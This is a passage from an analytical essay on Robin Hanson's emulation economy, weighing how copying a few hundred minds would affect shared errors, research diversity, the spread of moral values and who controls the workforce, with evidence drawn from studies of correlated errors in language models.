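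The bonds between clans would be even weaker. Even if competition favoured superorganisms, several rivals might remain. Shulman thought a power with a large enough economic or technological lead could disarm the others, or many superorganisms could unite through agreements policed by joint inspection teams. Family loyalty may make such agreements harder. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Extended Family* quotes the economist Arnold Kling's summary of a book about clan-based societies, where people feel little obligation to members of other kinship groups. Hanson expects emulation clans to have a worse problem with nepotism than families do now, and thinks they would need strong policies to suppress it.

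## What a few hundred minds could and could not discover

Copies of one trained worker would agree easily, which suits work such as claims checking. Research depends partly on people who disagree or who notice what others miss. A workforce copied from a few hundred people would be far more capable than today's scientists but would have fewer points of view.

### What research would gain

Scientists' output is very unequal, so copying the best people would probably raise output more in research than in most jobs. If a field's leading chemist, Dora, does four times as much useful work as its average researcher, a thousand copies of her would do the work of 4,000 average researchers, and the field would pay to train her only once. Hanson also expects firms to copy whole teams, so copies of a team that had made one discovery could start on a hundred other problems the next morning.

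At a thousand times human speed, Dora would get through a 40-year career in about 15 days. Mathematicians and programmers could use nearly all of that time. Chemists would spend much of it waiting, because reactions would take as long as ever. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems. A program that checks mathematical proofs responds within seconds, but an attempt to make a new material can take months. To Dora, two months would feel like more than 160 years. Her copies would do a great deal of thinking for each experiment, and a wrong interpretation could spread widely among them before the next result corrected it.

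### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a thousand copies of Dora each estimate how much a new catalyst will raise a factory's output, and the factory uses the average. If their errors were independent, the high guesses would cancel the low ones and the average would be nearly exact. But the copies had the same teachers and trust the same shortcuts, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

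The correlation between two people's errors measures this tendency. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if the errors always match. Let w be the correlation between two copies from the same clan, and b the correlation between copies from different clans. If G clans of equal size each supply very many copies, then

effective number of independent judgements = 1 / (b + (w − b)/G)

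The formula follows from the variance of an average. In a very large crowd, the variance of the average error, as a fraction of the variance of one member's error, equals the correlation between the errors of two members picked at random. Two random members belong to the same clan with probability 1/G, so that correlation is w/G + b(1 − 1/G), or b + (w − b)/G. The average error of n independent people has 1/n of one person's variance, so the crowd does as well as 1/(b + (w − b)/G) independent people.

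Nobody can measure w or b for emulations yet. The table assumes that w is 0.5 and compares two values of b.

| Clans judging the question | Effective number if b = 0.05 | Effective number if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 |

The bottom row also applies to ten billion different people, because they share some errors too. On these assumptions, 300 clans of equal size judge almost as well as all of humanity. Clans of unequal size do somewhat worse. If 300 clans varied in size as firms do, their effective number would be about 24, and they would count as 14.5 judgements when b is 0.05.

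The loss is much larger within a single field, which might employ only two or three clans. If one copy's estimate typically misses by 10 percentage points, the average from one clan would miss by about 7, however many copies the clan had. The average from three clans would miss by 4.5, and from 300 clans by 2.3.

Shared error also weakens checking. Suppose a researcher overlooks a certain flaw 10 percent of the time. If a copy from her own clan reviews the work, both will miss the flaw 5.5 percent of the time. A reviewer from another clan would cut that to about 1.5 percent if b is 0.05. The real gap would depend on the type of flaw. Copies would catch one another's arithmetic slips quite well, because slips are mostly random, but they would rarely catch a misunderstanding from their shared education.

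Reviewers might also favour their own clan on purpose. Hanson expects this nepotism to make professional experts less reliable, so he thinks emulations would rely on them less.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models are the only minds that anyone can now copy and question in large numbers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models answering 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models,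 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used language models to screen job applicants. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had judged independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. An unusual research proposal, which needs only one funder to believe in it, would face the same problem if copies from two or three clans sat on every panel.

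Voting doesn't remove errors that most voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The vote also weighted weak and strong models equally, which would be less of a problem among clans that employers had already selected for ability.

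Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three leading models predict the answers to 568 questions, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters, using different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the arithmetic above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

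This suggests that b would be lower for clans than for language models. Companies train their models on much of the same text, while the originals would have grown up in different families and countries. But b could rise over time, because Hanson's emulations live in a few cities, know the same few hundred people, and might learn each subject from the same few teachers.

Selection would push b up from the start. Employers who put every candidate through the same trials would choose people who were good at what the trials measured, and those people might share any weakness the trials didn't detect. If that raised b from 0.05 to 0.1, any number of clans would count for at most 10 judgements instead of 20. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models suggests another way selection could raise b. Able people solve the easy problems, so the ones they still get wrong may be those with an especially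 tempting wrong answer.

A buyer of advice would therefore have some reason to look beyond the most able clan. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used a statistical procedure to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models when combining their forecasts. Models whose errors differed from the rest tended to get more weight (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy had almost no relation to weight. With only 15 models, a correlation of that size could be chance. But research on human crowds also finds that groups whose judgements are less correlated do better, even when their members are no more accurate individually.

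Whether two minds fail on the same problems may depend more on how they reason than on their opinions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to estimate how differently 38 models produced their answers. Pairs whose processes differed more shared fewer failures, even after allowing for ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The equivalent for clans would be to hire originals who reason differently, which an employer might not be able to tell from their stated beliefs.

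### Ideas that nobody has

Averaging judgements helps only if somebody has thought of the right question or method. Suppose one person in 1,000 would, with the right training, think of a certain approach to a problem. A random group of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including such a person, because the chance that none of them would think of it is 0.999^300, or 74 percent.

| How rare the idea is | Chance with 3 originals | Chance with 300 | Chance with 1,000 |
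|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 10% |

Among 100,000 different people in a field, about 100 could think of an idea that only one person in 1,000 could have. If having the idea depends on who the person is, a billion copies of 300 people would still provide only 300 chances of finding someone who could. Having 1,000 originals instead of 300 therefore matters a lot for discovery, though it matters little for shared error.

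The table's figures are for originals chosen at random, but employers wouldn't choose that way. If the idea were ten times as common among the people they choose, because it tends to occur to very able people, the 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including someone who would think of it. The chance would be 3 percent if the idea were a tenth as common among them, because it tends to occur to restless or stubborn people whom employers avoid.

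The second case seems more likely for ideas that go against a field's accepted views. An employer can find the fastest worker in a week's trial, but may need decades to learn who was right when everyone else was wrong. Bisht and colleagues describe how Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern in 1982 that accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he won the Nobel Prize 29 years after his discovery. An employer choosing whom to copy in 1983 would have had good reason to pass him over.

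Unscanned humans could supply some of the missing ideas, and everything people had already published would still be available. But if a human took a month to work out a proposal, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait about 80 years of its own time for it.

Experiments on whether language models all have the same ideas give mixed results. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 new responses from 15 models. They found that the river appeared in 80.5 percent of responses, while many other comparisons appeared less often. They also objected that the original study had no human answers to compare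 against, and showed that different prompts produce more varied output.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, then gave three language models each writer's background and asked them to write as that person would. The best model produced 75 percent as much variety as the people who wrote without AI. The most varied human writing came from non-native speakers, which suggests that 300 originals with many first languages would produce a wider range of ideas than 300 native English speakers.

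Studies conflict on how much AI models' scientific ideas vary. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models converged on similar ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found similar clustering among models that answer straight away, but models that first work through a problem step by step produced hypotheses that differed from one another's and from those of human scientists. Every model was still less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect, so even a varied group could share a blind spot.

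These experiments are a poor guide to how varied 300 people would be, because the originals would have lived separate lives, but a better guide to what a clan would gain by asking a thousand copies of one person the same question. If Dora first compares time to a river, most of her copies probably will too.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem that seems to favour variety. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best ones. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example, which the table below adapts. In it, a problem has four possible answers, and each solver can move from some of them to a better one.

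| Current answer | Its value | Dora moves to | Eli moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¼ | B | stays at A |
| B | ½ | stays at B | C |
| C | ¾ | D | stays at C |
| D (the best) | 1 | stays at D | stays at D |

If the starting answer is equally likely to be any of the four, Dora reaches an average value of 0.75 and Eli about 0.69, so Dora is the better solver. But if she starts at A, she gets stuck at B, and so does every copy of her. If she and Eli take turns from A, Dora moves to B, Eli moves to C, and Dora moves to D.

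The theorem compares a random group with the best solvers in a very large pool. Because it allows unlimited identical solvers, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of one person. This describes a committee of human experts poorly, but an employer of emulations could hire such a group.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as first stated, because it allowed two answers to have equal value. If Eli changed B to C, and a third solver changed C to B, they could go back and forth forever. The theorem holds if no two answers have the same value, but Thompson considered it trivial, with "no mathematical interest and little content".

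Romaniega supports her by showing how much the result depends on its assumptions. The assumptions are that the best solver sometimes fails, that nobody ever makes an answer worse, and that for every answer short of the best, somebody can improve it. A large enough random group will then include someone who can improve each answer where others get stuck, as well as the best solver. Romaniega doesn't dismiss diversity, but he proves that ability beats it under different assumptions, which he considers more realistic.

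Daniel Kuehn in 2017 and Daniel Singer in 2019 defended Hong and Page, focusing on the computer simulations that accompanied the theorem. Thompson had argued that the random groups succeeded because of their randomness, and Singer replied that they succeeded because they were diverse. In separate work, Singer, Patrick Grim and others found that the result depended on how random the problem itself was.

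The theorem therefore can't show that a few hundred originals would be too few. It is more useful as a prompt to ask whether anyone in a field can make progress where its leading clan is stuck. There might be no such person among three clans, but there very likely would be among ten billion people.

The theorem also leaves out some of the value of copies. Romaniega uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao work on a famous unsolved problem. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, 99 of them would add nothing. In reality they could divide the work, and one could continue where another had stopped. Copying would help most when a problem needs more effort in a known direction, and least when the original person is looking in the wrong place.

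### Mixed teams and uniform teams

The same trade-off appears when researchers put language models in teams. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave difficult questions to teams of up to 30 models. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own over two rounds. However large the team, copies of one model never produced more than about 1.2 effectively different answers to multiple-choice questions, or 1.8 to maths problems. Teams that mixed three different models could reach about 1.8 or 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on the maths.

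Conversation also reduced variety. On the maths problems, teams of 30 copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's produced about six different answers, more than teams that conferred, but were not noticeably more accurate. *Paradox of diversity* describes a similar effect in human societies, where closer contact can reduce diversity by encouraging conformity. Emulations could avoid some of this by copying a research team, keeping the copies apart and comparing their conclusions only at the end. But a team of four clans, copied a million times, would still count as about six independent judgements if w is 0.5 and b is 0.05.

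Variety can still matter more than the number of minds. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, ran teams of AI agents on seven tests and found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. The agents might differ in their underlying model, instructions or tools. The experiments used fairly small models and questions with known answers, which research problems seldom have.

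*When Agents Disagree* (2026) compares a mixed team to a varied pool of talent, which helps a scout only if the scout can recognise the best performer. In the Colombian law test, the 15 models' answers nearly always included the right one, but voting didn't reveal which one it was. Mathematicians could check a strange proposal from a minor clan. But in a field where experiments take months, members of the leading clan would have to judge the proposal before it was tested, and they would be the least likely to see its merit.

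Too much variety may also make a team less effective. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that one system for generating research ideas did best with eight agents and a diversity setting of 50 percent. *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams* (Boudreau and Kaushik, 2024) reports a field experiment in which the most effective human teams had two members from each of two fields, provided both fields were related to the problem. Emulation firms could study this far more precisely by putting copies of the same people into hundreds of different teams.

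### Getting variety out of one mind

A clan could also make its members more different from one another. Copies diverge as they gain experience, so the simplest way is to train them differently and not reset them. Hanson expects employers to want workers who perform consistently but trainees who vary widely, because they can copy the best trainee. He also expects teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

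Training copies of the same person differently would help more the more an idea depends on training rather than on temperament and childhood. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a particular idea, and each of 300 originals is trained in ten different ways. If the versions differed as much as separate people do, there would in effect be 3,000 people, and the chance that at least one would have the idea would rise from 26 to 95 percent. If each extra version counted for only a tenth of a new person, the chance would be 43 percent.

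Two experiments suggest that groups of language models gain little from modest changes in training or instructions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports training the same model twice, changing only the random starting conditions. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second version raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Yang and colleagues gave models different personas and let them vote. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points on a school maths test and a school science test.

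Different careers should change a person more than different random numbers change a model. If one copy of Dora spent 30 years studying metals and another spent 30 years studying proteins, they would know different facts and see different analogies. Both would still have her patience and her taste in problems, and they would dislike thinking about the same things.

Clans could also use copies saved at different ages. If Dora's clan saved a copy of her before she began her doctorate, it could restart that copy and teach her a rival theory, or show her the evidence without telling her what the field believes. The younger Dora's mind would be more flexible, so she might accept an idea that the older one would reject. Tweaks might add some more variety, for example by making a cautious researcher bolder, but every clan would have much the same tweaks to choose from.

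A clan would have to pay for all this. Most copies trained in unpopular theories would find nothing, and in most years they would earn less than copies trained in the usual way. Other clans could also use much of any breakthrough. Clans that cared only about next year's wages would therefore train too few unusual researchers. A similar conflict may already exist among human scientists who use AI. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41 million papers that found these scientists published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics in science shrank by 4.6 percent as AI use spread.

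### Small improvements and large ones

Hanson expects most innovation in an emulation economy to come, as it does now, from many small improvements that workers make on the job. Caplan asked on Bet On It why this pattern wouldn't reverse if nearly all the innovators were copies of a small number of people. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had cited evidence that most past innovation came from many small steps, and that he had no idea why Caplan thought greater similarity among innovators would change that.

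Caplan didn't explain his reasoning, and the arithmetic above suggests the opposite of a reversal. The small improvements a worker finds often depend on the job. A copy of Ana who checks hail claims will notice a badly designed form that another copy checking shipwreck claims never sees, so a million similar workers in different jobs could still find many different improvements. A large departure from accepted ideas is more likely to need an unusual person. Narrowing the range of originals should therefore reduce large innovations more than small ones, so small ones would make up an even bigger share of the total.

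Caplan still has a point about the number of innovations. Copies doing the same job would often notice the same improvement, and the second copy to notice it would add nothing. If Ana overlooked a better way of checking claims, a million copies of her might overlook it too, until someone from another clan saw how they worked.

Hanson expects innovation to matter less to emulations than to us, because their economy could grow quickly just by building more computers and running more workers on them. It might therefore keep doubling every few weeks even if its researchers were missing important ideas. But he says innovation would still matter greatly.

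## Whose values would steer the economy

An employer who copies a chemist for her output also copies her moral views. Suppose the chemist, Dora, believes that preventing animal pain is the best use of people's money. If a million laboratories run copies of her, the copies will take that belief to the committees they sit on, the trainees they teach and, if emulations can vote, the polls. No employer will have intended this, and most will never ask about her views.

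The workforce's values could move away from humanity's when researchers choose whom to scan, when some clans outgrow others, and when engineers and trainers alter the copies. Scanning few people mostly makes the workforce's values depend more on chance, while competition between clans pushes them in a particular direction. Alteration could take minds outside the human range.

### A small founding population

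When a few individuals start a new population, their descendants inherit whatever those few happened to carry. Biologists call this a founder effect. In the 1960s the geneticist Victor McKusick and his colleagues studied a rare form of dwarfism among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and traced it to one couple who had immigrated in 1744. The gene gave nobody an advantage, but it became common there because the community began small and its members married one another.

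Moral views could spread through an emulation economy in the same way. Suppose one person in 1,000 thinks that the suffering of wild animals is the world's most urgent problem. In a population of ten billion, ten million people would hold this view. If 300 originals were chosen at random, the arithmetic used earlier for missing ideas gives a 74 percent chance that no emulation would hold it. The view's expected share of the workforce is still one in 1,000, because if one of the originals does hold it, her whole clan will too.

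Common views would survive, but their shares could change a lot. If clan sizes vary as firm sizes do, 300 clans would reflect human views only about as reliably as 24 clans of equal size. A view that 30 percent of people hold would typically end up about 9 percentage points above or below 30 percent among emulations. A view that 60 percent of people hold would have about a one in six chance of becoming a minority view.

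Volunteers for scanning wouldn't be a random sample, either. In 1994 Hanson thought many of the first people scanned might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Only several hundred people have been frozen this way, and they presumably agree about death and technology more than most people do. Volunteers would also tend to believe that the emulation would be them, a view most philosophers surveyed in 2020 rejected. That belief could become nearly universal among emulations even if no one had found a better argument for it.

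This is in tension with Hanson's expectation that emulations will be religious. In his chapter summaries, Hanson says traditional religions can continue if they clarify their doctrines on death and on the sins of copies. But a believer who thinks the soul stays behind would probably refuse to be scanned, even if her religion made her very productive.

Some evidence suggests that the diversity of a founding population affects culture for a very long time. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, studied folklore, music, how people picture common concepts, and the spread of norms and attitudes. They report that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations have more diverse cultures today, even though common environments and social norms have made people more alike. Copying should preserve a founder's outlook much more faithfully than descent does, because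 children can reject what their parents teach them, while a new copy starts out with every opinion the original had.

### Who values life when it is hard

In a 1994 essay, Hanson conceded that few productive people today would accept a subsistence wage, which would limit the growth of the emulated population if values stayed the same. But he expected values to change, because the few who did accept would multiply until their views became the norm. Competition would select capable people "who value life even when life is hard", along with investors' favourites, whom he expected to have the most extreme and pliable values.

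The wage argument is enough to support this claim, provided that some people hold such values and are good at their jobs. Even one willing person in a million would be enough. Some views would almost certainly be absent among the clans. For example, anyone who thinks it wrong to create a person for a life of nearly constant work would refuse to be copied, so no clan would hold that view even if half of humanity did.

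Hanson expected that, over many generations of copying, competition would favour people who got the highest long-term return on their wealth and spent little on "frills" that didn't add to it. People who simply love making copies would become numerous for a while and then run out of money, and people too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground from the start.

Hanson used the same reasoning to predict how emulations would treat risk. Suppose a family of copies could bet each week on a fair coin, either tripling its stake or losing it. If the family bet everything each time, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten weeks, but if it bet a quarter of its wealth, that wealth would typically grow by about 6 percent a week. Hanson therefore expected emulations to be cautious with repeated bets, although nearly indifferent to risk over the long run.

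James Hughes found these passages the most troubling in the essay. In his debate with Hanson, he asked how this differed from "a radical Social Darwinism" that would eliminate anyone who might want unions or minimum wage laws.

Hughes's worry is more plausible for unions than for opinions. An employer will make fewer copies of Ana if they go on strike, because strikes cost him money. But a copy who privately favours a minimum wage checks as many claims as one who doesn't. Competition directly selects for or against a value only if the value changes the cost of the work, and most moral views would rarely do that.

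### Weak correlations at the top

Views that don't affect job performance can still become more or less common among emulated workers if they are correlated with traits that do. Even a weak correlation is enough, because the people copied would come from the extreme top of the range of ability.

Suppose attitudes on some moral question follow a bell curve, and one person in 1,000 is far enough along it to hold a particular outlook. Suppose also that each of the 300 originals is the best of 10 billion people at some job. The table shows how the correlation between the attitude and job performance affects the outlook's chances of appearing among the originals.

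| Correlation with performance | How common the outlook is among originals | Chance that at least one of 300 holds it |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1 in 31 | Almost 100% |
| +0.1 | 1 in 145 | 87% |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| −0.1 | 1 in 11,000 | 3% |
| −0.2 | 1 in 240,000 | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.1 is so weak that you could infer almost nothing about someone's work from their outlook. But it would still make that outlook about seven times as common among the originals, or about eleven times as rare if the correlation were negative. The effect would be smaller if employers chose from fewer people, but still large for rare outlooks.

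It is much harder to say which outlooks would gain. Psychologists usually find that conscientious people lean slightly conservative, while people who are open to new experience, or who score well on tests of reasoning, lean slightly liberal on social questions. Employers want both conscientiousness and ability, so selecting for both would have opposing effects on workers' politics. These findings also come from surveys of ordinary people and might not hold among the best few hundred workers in the world.

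### A return to farmers' values

Hanson predicts that emulations would move back towards the values of farming societies, which most people lived in until industry made them rich. In his summaries, emulations care more than we do about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety.

Hanson's theory starts with foragers, who lived in small egalitarian bands and whose rules mostly dealt with people who harmed the group by bragging, refusing to share or using violence. Farming required people to resist temptations that foragers could safely give in to, such as laziness, drugs and expensive status symbols. In *Forager, Farmer Morals* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that farming cultures therefore added religion and stronger social pressure. He thinks these pressures weaken as people get richer, so rich societies have been drifting back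 towards foragers' values, but that poor emulations would feel the pressures again.

He also expected emulations to be strict about keeping promises, obeying the boss and not stealing. They would feel something like disgust at anything that risked a computer virus or the theft of a mind. They would be even more loyal to their clans than farmers were to their families, and relaxed about sex unless it wasted time.

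The support for this theory is uneven. Hanson draws on *The Good Earth*, a 1931 novel about Chinese farmers that he calls more a morality tale than a documentary. He also draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that American liberals rely mainly on concerns about harm, fairness and liberty, while conservatives also appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that the contrast between foragers and farmers captures the difference between rich and poor in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The survey data show that difference, but the idea that it descends from the shift to farming is an interpretation.

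Caplan, on Econlib (2016), objected that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. By his account, rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. If he is right, poorer emulations would be more traditional about religion and hierarchy, as Hanson expects, but they would also be keener on redistribution, whereas Hanson expects them to care less about sharing. The people most hostile to redistribution might still predominate among emulations, but that would be because employers preferred to copy them, not because they were poor.

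It is also unclear whether poverty would affect emulations the way it affected farmers. A farmer who spent his seed money on drink might see his children starve, and his neighbours had seen it happen. Hanson's emulations never go hungry, and they grew up as humans in societies rich enough to scan brains. They might behave like farmers at work to keep their jobs, but otherwise hold on to their childhood values. I find the predictions about promises and obedience fairly convincing, since employers would pay for both, but the one about religion much less convincing.

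### Alterations that pay

Choosing among existing people can't produce a mind outside the human range. Even the most driven original has friends and some sense of humour. Changing the copies could produce minds outside that range.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger of competition between uploaded minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy jokes, games, music and love partly because such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but these activities may not remain useful. An uploaded mind that only worked, and bought standard software for tasks it did inefficiently itself, might earn more than one that kept its hobbies. Over time, the economy could fill with very capable systems that lacked everything we care about, possibly including consciousness.

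Shulman raised the same worry about changes to emulation software. If a change made workers more productive but carried some risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it.

Suppose engineers find a tweak that makes claims checkers 6 percent faster but has a 5 percent chance of changing what they care about. Ana's clan refuses it. Ben's clan accepts, and his copies now check 10.07 claims an hour while hers check 10, so insurers start replacing her. Her clan then accepts the tweak too, and her copies reach 10.6. Ana is ahead again and buyers pay about half a cent less per claim, but both clans have taken the risk. After twenty such tweaks, the chance that a clan's values have changed at least once is 64 percent.

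The clan could test altered copies before using them, as Shulman suggested doing to check loyalty, and discard any whose values had changed. That would reduce the risk if the tests caught the change. The clan could also keep a copy of the unaltered Ana in storage, but she couldn't earn enough to pay for a computer to run on.

Hanson doubts that alterations would go so far. Because brains are complex and engineers understand them poorly, he thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely. He expects their inclinations towards art, sex and parenting to weaken but not disappear. Features would last longest if they support social life, serve as shared standards, or are common to most mammals.

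Tom West, a reader of Caplan's Econlib post, found this implausible. He thought anyone able to emulate a brain would understand it well enough to remove self-awareness and keep the intellect, especially with unlimited copies to experiment on. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working.

Neither of them has evidence about emulations. Bostrom's outcome is unlikely unless engineers can redesign minds, in which case the originals' values may not last.

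### Starting from human minds

The main safety argument for emulation is that copies of real people start with human values. Every original would have grown up among other people and would know pain, friendship and shame from experience. Engineers who train an AI system have to instil human values, and may instil something that only looks similar. An accurate emulation would already have its original's values.

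However, human values vary widely and include those of tyrants. Employers would also select for output, so a cruel but brilliant original might pass every trial. The argument is strongest as a claim about the worst outcomes, because even an economy of badly chosen people would contain love, grief and jokes, at least until someone altered the copies.

Emulation could also make values easier to keep. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that future people could preserve whole human minds and ask them what they think about new choices. A clan could run a copy of Ana saved before its first tweak and ask whether she approves of how her descendants have changed. No human society has been able to consult its founders after their deaths. Ana would need time to understand her descendants' world, however, and they would be free to ignore her.

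Shulman's resets would keep a clan's values from drifting, but they would also keep the clan from learning that it had been wrong. If a merchant in 1750 could have copied his best clerk and reset the copies every month, the copies would still have the clerk's 1750 views on slavery today.

A few hundred people might also include most major moral views. A random group of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including someone with any given view that one person in 100 holds, so the large religions and the main political traditions would almost certainly all be represented. Originals from many countries would be more varied than most parliaments. But the group would not be random, because people would choose whether to volunteer and employers would choose whom to copy. A view could also be present only in a clan too small for anyone to notice.

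### Does a good future need many outlooks?

How much a missing view matters depends on how groups settle disagreements. A view that one person in 1,000 holds has little influence if the majority decides everything, but it can matter a lot if groups bargain.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on the right moral view. They see more hope in trade between people with different views, as long as power isn't too concentrated and nobody gets their way by making threats. Suppose Ana's clan cares most about protecting old forests, and Ben's cares most about sparing short-lived copies from pain. Ben's clan could support a large forest reserve if Ana's clan supported a ban on painful training. Each clan would get most of what it wanted and give up little.

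In this kind of bargaining, a view can have influence even if only a tiny clan holds it, but not if no clan does. Having 1,000 originals instead of 300 would therefore help rare views as much as it helps rare ideas. Humans who were never scanned could also bargain for views that no emulation holds. Hanson expects these humans' total wealth to grow quickly while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

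Hanson's recent work is also about a lack of variety, but between whole cultures. Since April 2024 he has written dozens of posts on what he calls cultural drift. Readers on Overcoming Bias quote him as saying that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. He thinks that with little variety and little selection, values are drifting away from what a society needs to survive, and he treats falling birth rates as the clearest symptom.

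One of his readers objected that Catholic Europe was fairly uniform until printing and Protestantism broke it up, so today's uniformity might not last either. Another thought that many of the lost cultures were cruel and superstitious, and that losing them was an improvement. A third argued that online communities now differ from one another more than the English-speaking countries do, and a fourth replied that people in those communities still have to live under the same laws.

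In the Overcoming Bias post *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson now thinks the most likely fix for cultural drift is for people to develop emulations or human-level AI before a shrinking population brings a long pause in innovation. He considers the ways today's culture might reform itself unlikely to work. But he doesn't take for granted that digital minds would fix the problem. In another post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he notes that minds made in our image would get their norms from their own cultures, which might also have too little variety and selection.

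In Hanson's forecast of an emulation economy, selection is strong because wages are near subsistence and losing clans disappear, but there may be little of the kind of variety he cares about. In his Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he distinguishes shallow customs, such as food and clothes, from deep ones, such as attitudes to death, war and democracy. Small groups can easily differ in shallow customs, but only large groups can differ in many of the deep ones. A clan could eat whatever virtual food it liked, but it couldn't have its own law on the rights of short-lived copies while sharing a city with 300 other clans. Since most emulations would live in a few cities, there might be only a few versions of such a law.

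Hanson fears that values will drift away from whatever helps a society survive, while Bostrom fears that competition will push values towards survival at the expense of everything else. Subsistence wages would largely solve Hanson's problem and make Bostrom's worse. Trade between clans might protect some of what competition would otherwise remove, but a clan whose members earn only enough to pay for their hardware has little to offer, and what it could get would depend on who owned the computers.

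## Who would control the workforce

If copies of Ana check nearly all insurance claims, several parties have some power over the work. Ana could have refused the scan, and her copies could strike. The owner of her file could stop making copies, the owners of the computers could switch them off, and a government could tax or ban the whole business. Human shareholders are behind most of these parties. How much each party could charge depends on how easily the others could do without it.

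### The file and the computers

The owner of Ana's file can withhold it, but insurers could then hire Ben, so the owner can earn only about 5 cents an hour on each computer that costs $1 an hour. If Ana had the same lead in every job her copies did, a billion copies working around the clock would earn the owner about $438 billion a year on sales of about $9 trillion. A company that bought the files of the nine best checkers would compete only with the tenth best, who is about 10 percent slower than Ana, and could keep about 11 cents an hour on each computer.

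This income lasts only while nobody else has the file. If a thief sold a second set of Anas, the two sellers would undercut each other until a claim cost 10 cents and neither made a profit. In his chapter summaries, Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. On Overcoming Bias, he trusts in better computer security, such as operating systems whose core is provably secure. Caplan asked on Bet On It why viruses wouldn't plague emulations as germs plague us. If they did, owning the best mind might be profitable only briefly, though copies of that mind would still fill the jobs.

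The owners of the computers would do much better while computers were scarce. At $3 a claim, Ana's owner would have to pay just over $28.50 an hour for each computer to outbid Ben's owner, and would keep about $1.50. Whatever the price of a claim, the bid from Ben's owner would set the rent, and the computer's owner would get about 95 percent of what Ana earns.

Computer rents would fall towards $1 as factories built more computers. But a company that controlled every suitable computer could keep them scarce, and at $3 a claim it would make $27.50 an hour from each copy. That monopoly would be worth far more than a monopoly over the best mind, because the second-best mind is nearly as good, while nothing can replace a computer.

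### Licensing a person

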